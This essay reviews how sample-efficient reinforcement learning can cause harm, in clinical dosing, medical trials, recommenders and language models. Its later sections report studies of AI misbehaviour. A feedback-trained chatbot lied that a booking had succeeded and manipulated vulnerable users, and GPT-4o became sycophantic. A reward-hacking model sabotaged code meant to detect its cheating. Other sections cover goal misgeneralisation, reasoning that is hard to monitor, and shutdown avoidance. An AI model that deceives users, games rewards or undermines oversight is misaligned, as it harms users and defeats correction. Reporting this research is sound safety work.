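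The evidence on the AI Clinician's tendency to recommend more vasopressor and less fluid is similarly indirect. The largest earlier trial of restricting fluids stopped for futility without showing fewer deaths. A critical care specialist writing on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal discusses a trial of early vasopressors versus fluids in which more patients died in the vasopressor group, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. These results don't support a general shift from fluids to vasopressors, but they don't refute a policy that treats each patient differently.

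### Tests with doctors and with patients

Researchers have also tested how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios, some chosen because the AI Clinician's doses differed from those the real doctors had given. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) had experts score the possible treatments for each case, then compared how often physicians picked the best one with how often the AI recommended it. These experiments can show whether doctors would catch a bad recommendation, which affects q, but not whether patients would live longer.

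Diabetes is an easier condition for first trials in real patients, because doctors can tell from a blood sugar reading within hours whether a dose was about right. Guangyu Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a system on hospital records to recommend insulin doses, then tried it on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and no patient had severe low blood sugar. But the trial had no comparison group, and blood sugar often improves in hospital anyway. With only 16 patients, the true rate of severe episodes could still be as high as about 19%, by the rule of three.

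### Staying close to what doctors do

If the danger lies in treatments that the records don't cover, one answer is to keep the learner from choosing them. Offline methods often do this with the kind of pessimism described earlier for learned models. *Conservative Q-learning*, a popular method, lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare or absent in the data.

Pessimism alone may not be enough. In *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning to choose doses of two anaesthetics, propofol and ketamine, for older patients with burns. They trained on 614 anaesthesia episodes and compared the full system with a version that had the same pessimism but no fixed dose limits. The scores come from off-policy evaluation, where a policy that imitates the doctors scores 1.000.

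| Policy | Estimated score | Unsafe actions | Breaches of a dose limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of doctors | 1.000 | 6.8% | not reported |
| Offline learning without dose limits | 1.214 | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Offline learning with dose limits | 1.289 | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Judged by its score alone, the version without limits looks like a clear improvement on the doctors, yet it took more unsafe actions than the policy that imitated them. (In their text, Yuan and colleagues describe it as scoring higher than the full system too, but their table of results shows the opposite.)

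The fixed limits must have removed the breaches, because both versions had the pessimism that Yuan and colleagues credit. The system cuts any propofol dose above 100 micrograms per kilogram per minute down to that limit, and does the same for ketamine at 20. No policy can breach a limit that the software enforces, so we can infer little from the 0.0% about how patients would do. Yuan and colleagues counted unsafe actions by running each policy in a learned model of patients, which they call their most important limitation. They want a randomised trial before any hospital uses the system. The system also withholds its advice when its confidence is low, which happened at 7.3% of decisions.

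Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, leave far more of the decisions to doctors. Their method, PROP-RL, decides once a day whether a patient who needs extra oxygen should get a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid from the body. It learned from 29,765 hospital stays, and Lee and colleagues tested it on 6,805 stays from the following year. It works as follows:

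1. It groups patients into states, and tries many groupings on ten different splits of the data instead of relying on one.
2. It excludes actions that doctors rarely took in a given state, and steers the policy away from states and actions with high uncertainty.
3. It finds the states in which neither choice makes much difference to survival, and leaves those to the doctors.

The final policy had 60 states. It left the decision to doctors in 36 and matched what most doctors did in 22. In the remaining two, it always gave the diuretic, which doctors gave only about a third of the time.

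A policy this close to current practice is much easier to evaluate. If doctors agree with a policy 80% of the time at each of eight decisions, 17% of patients receive treatment that matches it throughout, compared with 0.4% if they agree half the time. PROP-RL's estimate was about as precise as one from 3,168 patients, almost half of those in the test. When Lee and colleagues removed the third step, every policy they trained differed too much from the doctors' to evaluate reliably.

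The estimated benefit was modest, with the death rate falling from 6.2% to 5.7%. The confidence interval for the reduction, from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, just includes zero. Among patients who passed through either of the two states where the policy's choice differed from that of most doctors, the estimated death rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. These patients were older on average and had mild kidney problems, which may be why their doctors hesitated. If the doctors also had reasons that aren't in the records, some of that benefit may not be real.

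Lee and colleagues also tested how bad the results could be if someone took shortcuts. With one split of the data and one grouping of patients, the worst policy had an estimated death rate of 7.5%, higher than the doctors' 6.2%. Someone who trained that policy without evaluating it carefully would have had no reason to suspect that it was worse than the doctors.

An offline learner can therefore be fairly safe if it stays close to what doctors already do. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this approach because nobody can use records to evaluate a treatment that doctors have never tried. The records may show which existing treatment works best, but doctors would have to give a new one to patients to find out whether it is better.

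### The ECMO trials

In the early 1980s, newborns with severe lung failure often died on conventional ventilation. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood, gave them another chance. Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan believed ECMO worked but needed a randomised trial to show it, and they wanted as few infants as possible to get the worse treatment.

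The researchers used a rule called randomised play-the-winner, which is much like a bandit algorithm. The rule works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each infant, they draw a ball, give that treatment and put the ball back. If the infant survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the infant dies, they add one for the other treatment.

The first infant got ECMO and survived, and the second got conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, so the third infant had a 75% chance of ECMO, and each survivor raised the chance further. The third infant and the nine after it all received ECMO and survived.

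The trial worked very well as a way of learning while treating patients, because only one of the 12 infants received conventional treatment, which turned out to be worse than ECMO. But when Bartlett and colleagues published the result in 1985, it convinced few people, because the evidence against conventional treatment was a single death. If one of the 12 infants was going to die whatever the treatment, there was about a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one without ECMO. Statisticians argued for years about how to analyse the trial.

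Others therefore ran more trials. In Boston, O'Rourke and colleagues (1989) randomised infants until four had died on one of the treatments, then gave every later infant the other. In Britain, the UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group (1996) gave each infant an equal chance of either treatment and stopped early when the difference became clear.

| Trial | How infants were assigned | Deaths with conventional treatment | Deaths with ECMO |
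|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | Play-the-winner | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, 1989 | Random until four deaths on one treatment | 4 of 10 | 1 of 29 |
| Britain, 1996 | Equal chances | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

In the British trial, 54 of the 92 infants on conventional treatment died, compared with about 30 if they had died at the ECMO group's rate. The Michigan rule kept such excess deaths to a minimum within its own trial. But it produced too little evidence about conventional treatment to settle whether ECMO was better, so more infants went without ECMO in later trials.

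Here two kinds of sample efficiency conflicted, keeping regret low and learning which treatment is better. Early bad luck could also have skewed the rule's assignments toward the worse treatment, as it can with other bandit algorithms. If the first infant had died on ECMO and the second had survived on conventional treatment, the third would have had a 75% chance of getting the worse treatment.

### Learning when to send a reminder

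Online learning is much easier to justify when a bad action does little harm. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella et al., 2024) describes Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decides whether to send each participant a message, which adds up to around 11,000 decisions for about 80 participants. A bad decision means someone gets an annoying message or misses a useful one.

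The designers still took precautions. They finalized the algorithm before the trial, tested it in simulations, and had software check for faults while the trial was running. The reward is the quality of brushing minus a penalty for sending too many messages, because people who get too many may start to ignore them. The algorithm pools data from all participants, so it doesn't start from nothing with each person. If part of the system fails, the app falls back on a schedule prepared in advance.

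The most important safeguard for learning keeps the probability of sending a message between 20% and 80%, however good or bad messages appear to be, so the algorithm can't give up on an option after a few unlucky results. This also fixes much of what goes wrong with hospital records, because the algorithm chooses at random with known probabilities. There are no hidden reasons behind its decisions, and researchers know exactly which weights to use when they evaluate another policy. For a single decision, no weight can exceed 1/0.2 = 5. Brushing also follows soon after each message, so researchers can learn something from every decision instead of having to match all 140 decisions.

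In Oralytics, the 20% minimum leads to some unnecessary or missed messages. In the Michigan trial, the same minimum would have put two or three of the 12 infants on conventional treatment, on average. Based on the British figures, each of those infants' risk of death would have been about 26 percentage points higher than with ECMO.

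## What do recommender systems show, where interactions are plentiful?

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs or articles to show each user. The largest platforms collect billions of interactions, and very few of these could hurt anyone on their own. Any harm probably builds up slowly, as someone sleeps less or gets angrier over many months. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) notes that recommenders often serve the same users for months or years, but engineers commonly train them to predict whether a user will briefly engage with the next item.

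Training on fewer interactions does little to reduce this kind of harm. As with the phone-packing robots, N and M in the harm formula count mostly the same interactions. Suppose a platform makes a billion recommendations a day and uses 5% of them to explore. If 2 in 10,000 exploratory recommendations do harm, and 1 in 10,000 of the others, then exploration causes 10,000 harms a day and the other recommendations cause 95,000, for a total of 105,000. A learner that needs half as much exploration lowers the total to 102,500, which is just over 2% less.

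Slow changes are also hard to see in the data. If each video on a topic raises a user's interest in it by 0.01%, nobody could detect the effect in one session, but twenty such videos a day would double the interest within a year.

### A recommender that learns from its predecessors' logs

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described an agent that helped choose videos on YouTube. Its state was a summary of the user's history, and its action was to propose videos from a catalogue of millions. Videos the user didn't click earned no reward, and the agent added up rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours. It was one of many programs that proposed videos, and a separate model ranked all the proposals before users saw any.

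The engineers couldn't build a realistic simulator of YouTube's users, so the agent could learn a video's reward only after a system had recommended it to a real person. It trained on logs that arrived every few hours. Most of the recommendations in them came from other systems, which biased the logs towards what those systems showed most often. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items whose rewards are 1 to 10, and an old system that shows the worst item 10 times in 55 and the best once in 55. An agent that isn't corrected for this bias ends up choosing item i with probability i(11 − i)/220. It picks the best item 4.5% of the time and each of the two middle items 13.6%.

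The remedy is to weight each record by the same ratio used in off-policy evaluation. Chen and colleagues capped the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%, perhaps because the agent learned too much from a few videos that had done well by luck.

The exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for all later choices and by a factor for how often each policy brings users into a given state. Chen and colleagues left these out because the full product varies too much to learn from, so the agent's training ignored most of the ways a new policy would change the situations the agent met.

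YouTube shows a whole page of videos, so the correction was adjusted again. If the agent draws K times and picks a video with probability π each time, the video appears with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. The adjustment multiplies each update by the slope of this expression, K(1 − π)^(K−1). With K = 16, the multiplier is about 14 for a video with a probability of 1%, but only 0.08 for one at 30%, which leaves room for other good videos. In a simulation with two good items and eight poor ones, the ordinary correction put almost all the probability on the best item. With the adjustment for K = 2, the two good items shared it roughly 0.6 to 0.4, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

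Chen and colleagues ruled out showing random videos because this would probably have led to inappropriate recommendations. Their agent instead sampled from the videos it already rated as likely choices. Sampling made no significant difference to viewing time, so exploration seems to have done users little harm by that measure. The table shows how each change to the training affected users in live tests. The gains can't be added up, because each test started from the improved system that the previous test had produced.

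| Change to training | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration data from 5% of users | +0.07% | not reported |
| Off-policy correction | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjustment for a page of videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

People viewed more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of greater enjoyment. The next change slightly lowered the number of videos viewed but raised viewing time, and they counted that as a better experience too. Either measure could also rise because people find it hard to stop watching.

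### What platforms reported in 2025 and 2026

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has replaced much of its older recommender with OneRec, a single model that generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes tests on two feeds with 400 million daily users. When a learned reward model picked among OneRec's suggestions, time spent in the app rose by 0.54% on the main feed and 1.24% on the other. Kuaishou then expanded OneRec to about a quarter of its traffic.

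The second version learns directly from users' reactions. According to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the system compares how long someone watched a video with how long they watched other videos of similar length. The top quarter of videos on this comparison get +1, any video the user marks as disliked gets −1, and the rest don't count. In a one-week test, time in the app rose by 0.47% and 0.74% on the two feeds compared with the first version. For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, a 0.5% increase is 18 seconds. Across 400 million such people, it is two million hours a day. We can't tell from these measurements whether the extra time did them any good.

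The source of the data mattered as well as the amount. When the reinforcement learning used only logs from the older recommender, comments on the main feed fell by 5.0%. When it also used the results of OneRec's own recommendations, comments rose by 6.4%, with about the same number of training samples. A platform that wants to learn more from each sample therefore has a reason to let the learner act on real users.

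In a further test, OneRec-V2 handled all requests from 1% of traffic. Likes, comments and similar reactions rose by 9.6% to 29.2%, but views of cold-start videos (new ones with little viewing data) fell by 44.7% on one feed and 36.7% on the other. The reward has no term for the people who make new videos or for the variety that users will find later. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), a study of a short-video platform with billions of users, found that exploring uncertain content gave new and rarely seen videos more exposure, which improved users' experience in the long run. A one-week test is too short to detect a long-term loss in users' experience.

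Learning from dislikes can also make training unstable. Suppose a user dislikes a video that the policy already shows with a probability of only 0.001. The usual update grows as the probability shrinks, so a few such records can dominate training. The GBPO method, introduced with OneRec-V2, makes this update about a thousand times smaller while still learning from every record. Zheng, Li and colleagues found in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) that GBPO trained more stably than the alternatives on public datasets, with competitive accuracy.

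It is less clear whether any of these systems optimize for long-term satisfaction. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, argue that deployed systems such as OneRec learn to align with a reward model instead. Their own music recommender keeps several of the later ratios that Chen and colleagues dropped. It is trained to maximize total reward over a listening session, which is still short compared with the months over which tastes change. The recommender beat simpler methods in off-policy estimates, but Matveev and colleagues didn't test it on live listeners.

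Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe agents at YouTube, built on Google's Gemini models, that write new reward functions, train the ranking model on them, and choose which versions to try on live users. They warn that a model can get better at predicting a badly chosen reward while users become less satisfied. True satisfaction can be measured only after days or weeks, and even then the signal is noisy.

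### When recommendations change the users

A recommender can get better at predicting what people will click by learning more about them or by making them more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that a learner's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. These changes can be welcome, as when a collision warning leads to fewer collisions. In a news feed, moderate readers may leave, and those who remain may want more of the same content.

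One might try to prevent this by training the recommender to value only the next click, so that it gains nothing from changing its users. Krueger and colleagues used a small game to test whether this works. In each round, an agent either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. It stands for changing the users now to get better results later. Always cooperating gives an average reward of 0 and always defecting gives −0.5, but an agent that values only the current round should defect.

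Ordinary policy-gradient agents defected, as intended. They often cooperated instead when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to cooperate got higher rewards later, so the procedure copied it, although no single learner valued the future. Myopia could also fail without population-based training. A simple Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs.

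They then simulated a news site. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article always raises the user's interest in that topic. Users become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. The recommender's only objective is to predict the click.

With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed sooner, and interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site. Better predictions could explain part of this, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it, so only fairly accurate recommenders seem to have found the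 shortcut.

This experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of whether faster learners change people more, but its users were simulated, and the simulation's rules guaranteed that recommendations would change them. Population-based training also selects among 20 recommenders, so it learns in fewer time steps but uses the experience of all 20, which isn't sample efficiency in the strict sense.

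Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that changed its users would be moved before it could benefit. This worked well in the small game but not on the simulated news site.

Companies may create the same incentive unintentionally. An engineer who tests several recommenders for weeks and launches the one with the highest engagement is also selecting on long-term results. Wang, Wu and colleagues' agents do the same when they use live results to choose the next reward. A recommender that wins such a comparison may have served its users better or changed what they want. An experiment with simulated readers can't measure how often winning recommenders change what real users want.

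Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking before launch how a recommender would shift users' preferences. They train a model on past interactions to predict how a user's preferences develop, then use it to simulate the same users with a new recommender. They suggest comparing the result with "safe shifts", such as how preferences would develop if the recommendations were random.

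For each item a user picks, the method takes the engagement under the user's new preferences and subtracts what it would have been under the safe ones. Suppose someone would naturally have rated betting videos at 0.3, but after months of recommendations rates them at 0.9. Every betting video the person picks then adds 0.6 to the total. A high total is a warning, even though the same change would count as a success under an ordinary engagement measure.

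In the tests, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement pushed everyone's preferences towards the same point. A myopic recommender did so to a lesser extent. The long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one on a measure that accounts for unwanted preference shifts. The myopic one scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for those shifts, which still produced engagement.

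These users were also simulated, and Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence real recommenders have. The penalty also discourages harmless changes, such as discovering a love of opera through a recommender, because they too move users away from the preferences that random videos would have produced.

### Learning faster from a user's reactions

Suppose one user hates horror clips and another is trying to give up gambling but lingers on betting videos. A recommender that needs three reactions instead of fifty to learn a preference shows the first user 47 fewer horror clips, but it also detects the second user's weakness 47 videos sooner. Faster learning helps users when the reward matches what is good for them and harms them sooner when it doesn't.

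A more sample-efficient system can also learn to exploit rarer weaknesses in its users. If a system needs 1,000 examples and has a million conversations to learn from, it can find weaknesses shared by at least 1 in 1,000 users. If it needs only 10 examples, it can find those shared by 1 in 100,000. One person can supply ten examples in an evening, so the system could even learn a weakness that nobody else has.

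*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could happen with a chatbot. The researchers started with a language model that its developers had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations.

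Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them to give in.

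Few real people would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which most users gave sensible ratings. Each user's background text hinted at whether they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot or made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while acting normally with everyone else. An average over all users would barely show this, and the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

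The countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's test results more than its behaviour. Having another model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues expect more powerful methods, especially ones that explore better, to make manipulation more effective. They didn't test this, and their simulated vulnerable users were probably easier to recognise than real ones.

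The second OneRec report says that rewards based on user feedback avoid reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers want. Real feedback does remove the errors of a learned reward model. But in the booking example, the feedback came directly from simulated users, and the chatbot still earned good feedback by lying, because the users couldn't see what had gone wrong.

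### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

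OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions.

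The case shows that approval from real users can favour bad behaviour, but it isn't a clean test of learning from feedback, because the update included several changes and OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment. It also leaves open whether a more sample-efficient learner would have done better or worse. Plentiful interactions did help people notice the fault, since two days of widespread use revealed what earlier tests had missed. A change that took a year to affect people would be much harder to notice this way.

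OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help against flattery that people soon tire of. But in the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender that aimed for long-term engagement changed users' preferences the most. A longer horizon lets a learner take slow harm into account only if the reward counts that harm. Otherwise, it gives the learner more time to gain reward by changing people.

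### How easily do people change?

Changing people may be harder in practice than in simulations, and some earlier research suggested that language models were no more persuasive than ordinary political campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, and found that the models were more persuasive. Anthropic's Claude models persuaded people most and xAI's Grok least.

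These experiments show that a language model can change people's views when that is its task, but not whether small influences from a recommender add up over months, an assumption built into the simulated news site.

A recommender also differs from a model that argues for a position, because it chooses which topics people see. A recommender trained for engagement could learn to change whatever is easiest to change in each person. That may well be a habit, such as watching for another hour, and habits may respond differently from political opinions.

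Even small effects can matter on a large platform. Among 100 million users, a shift of one percentage point in opinion is equivalent to a million people changing their minds. If a recommender caused such a shift every two months, opinion would move six points in a year. But the effect could also level off or fade, and a test lasting a few weeks would be too short to show which happens.

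## Do faster learners generalise their capabilities in dangerous ways?

Most of the harms so far come from an agent that is bad at its task or has a poorly chosen reward. An agent could also be dangerous because it is good at things nobody expected it to be good at. One can build an argument that connects this danger to sample efficiency:

1. An agent that learns from few samples has to generalise further from each one.
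2. The same ability carries its skills into situations nobody has tested.
3. Testing and oversight run at human speed.
4. The time between the first sign of a dangerous skill and its full use therefore shrinks.

Most of the recent evidence concerns large language models, and it may not carry over to a robot that learns to insert plugs.

### What one training example can do

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) comes close to stating the first step of this argument. It predicts that as policies become more sample-efficient, their behaviour on complex tasks will depend more on how they generalise to situations unlike their training data. In one sense this must be true. If one agent trains on 1,000 situations and another on 100,000, and both meet a million after training, the first has less direct experience to rely on.

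Whether a faster learner also generalises better depends on why it needs less data. An agent that makes eight updates per real step instead of one learns more from the same situations, but it may just fit them more closely, and the extra updates don't make it more capable elsewhere. A pretrained agent, by contrast, starts with broad knowledge and only has to learn from the new data which part to use.

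In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a small language model that its developers had already trained on mathematics and trained it further on a single problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Its score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as after training on 1,209 problems that included that one. The model also got better at school science questions. Its score on the easier of two sets rose from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered that score to 42.2%.

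Training on this one example still took many interactions. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times at each training step, or about two million times over 2,000 steps. By the definition used for robots, which counts each attempt, the training wasn't sample-efficient.

The model also seems to have had most of the skill already. Another problem that worked well was to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. Before any training, the model could usually do everything except the last step, a cube root. Of 128 attempts, 57.8% ended in 12.7, the more accurate answer, and 6.3% in 12.8, the answer marked correct in the dataset. Wang and colleagues also raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points with no reward for correct answers, just by encouraging more varied output. With some examples, part of the improvement came from the model learning the expected answer format.

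*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports a similar effect across subjects. Training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one.

These results show that a low test score can be misleading, though not that a model can learn a new skill from one example. Someone who tested the first model before this training would have concluded that it could solve about a third of the problems, yet training on one more problem, with some computing time, was enough to double that. The same could happen with a dangerous skill. Testers can partly protect against this by doing the extra training before release and measuring the result.

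### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent's skills can carry over to a new situation even when its goal doesn't. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

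Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent remains capable in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers intended. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to cause very bad results, while an incapable one only causes accidents.

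Other agents made different mistakes. One learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another was trained in mazes with few keys and rewarded only for opening chests. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extended the definition to systems trained without reinforcement learning.

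The agents that did this were slow learners, trained with PPO, which requires a lot of experience. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so the agent couldn't have learned which of the two mattered, even from a billion levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

As with rare hazards, a fast learner is more likely to finish training without seeing a misplaced coin, but it should also learn more from each one it sees. A few counterexamples aren't always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, the agent learned to head for the top right corner, and kept doing so until the cheese's position varied across a fairly large area around that corner. It would be useful to train a fast and a slow learner to the same success rate in these games and then move the coin, but Langosco and colleagues compared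 different training levels, not learners of different speeds.

Faster learning could also make things worse more directly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of the reward. A better world model should make the agent less clumsy, but it can also increase goal misgeneralisation if the reward estimate is biased, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. World models are one of the main ways to reduce the number of samples an agent needs, so the same improvement could make an agent learn faster and become more dangerous.

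*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set their own targets and sometimes choose ones they can't reach. It adds a network that judges whether a target is feasible, so the agent can reject those that aren't. According to the paper, this should reduce both clumsiness and the pursuit of wrong goals. It wouldn't help in CoinRun, though, where the agent can easily reach the wrong goal, the end of the level.

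### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave no such answers. The broader misbehaviour didn't appear when the training examples kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class.

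Models trained on 500 different examples, repeated to give the same amount of training, misbehaved much less than those trained on 6,000. Broad misbehaviour therefore required a fair amount of varied data here, which doesn't fit the idea that learning from fewer samples makes a model generalise widely.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but much stronger on some questions than others. They tried different learning schedules, but none clearly allowed a model to learn the narrow task equally well without the wider damage. However, the model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, helped them predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If such predictions become reliable, testers will know before training starts where to look for damage.

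MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to ordinary reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program report success without solving the problem. Then they trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, in 12% of attempts it tried to weaken the code's ability to detect cheating.

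After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting was simpler and worked better. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. As with the insecure code, the effect depended on what the behaviour seemed to imply about the model's character as well as on the behaviour itself.

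In these experiments, a tendency to behave badly spread, not a new skill. The results support the claim that training affects behaviour nobody has tested. They provide much less evidence about whether a fast learner would suddenly acquire dangerous abilities, and neither experiment compared learners of different speeds.

### How much warning would people get?

Suppose a test can first detect a dangerous skill after n₁ samples, the skill is good enough to do serious harm after n₂, and the agent collects r samples a day. The warning time in days is then

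(n₂ − n₁) / r.

With n₁ = 20,000, n₂ = 120,000 and r = 10,000 samples a day, people have ten days of warning. A learner that is ten times as efficient reaches the two points after 2,000 and 12,000 samples, which leaves one day. If it takes a week to investigate a worrying result, people could finish in the first case but not in the second. Collecting data ten times as fast, by running the slow learner on ten times as many machines, would also cut the warning to one day.

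Developers can also pause training while they investigate. The outcome then depends on whether they run a test between n₁ and n₂, not on the number of days. If they test every 20,000 samples, they will catch the slow learner's new skill early, but the fast learner will already have passed 12,000 samples at the first test. Testing every 10,000 samples would solve this. The danger is greater if an agent keeps learning after release, when there may be no natural stopping point. The fleet of 16 robots described earlier received an updated policy after every 50 training steps.

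Only some testing runs at human speed. The plug-inserting robot would need 83 hours for 30,000 test trials, but 1,000 copies of a language model could run 30,000 ten-minute trials in five hours, and other models could grade the results.

People still have to decide what to test for. No test before the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, so faster testing wouldn't have found it. Some checks are also becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of a model's thinking may happen internally, where people can't see it by reading the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity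 directly.

### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts an especially abrupt version of this. He expects that an AI system will at some point generalise so well beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. Humans, similarly, reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares expects the system's good behaviour to break down at the same time, and calls this the "sharp left turn".

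His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire, not the goal of having descendants. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms instead of adopting reproduction as their goal. Similarly, a system trained to behave well may have learned only habits that happen to look right in training.

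Soares also argues that skills should generalise better than goals, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A learner therefore tends to end up with the same general abilities whatever it trains on, but no equally strong effect leads it to the goals people want. A system with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off, so greater ability would work against any training to accept shutdown.

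It is hard to know what evidence would count against this. Soares says a model's correct answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, because he expects models to do well on such tests before a sharp left turn. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI systems passing certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He can't say exactly which levels, and admits that his theory will probably not convince sceptics until it is too late.

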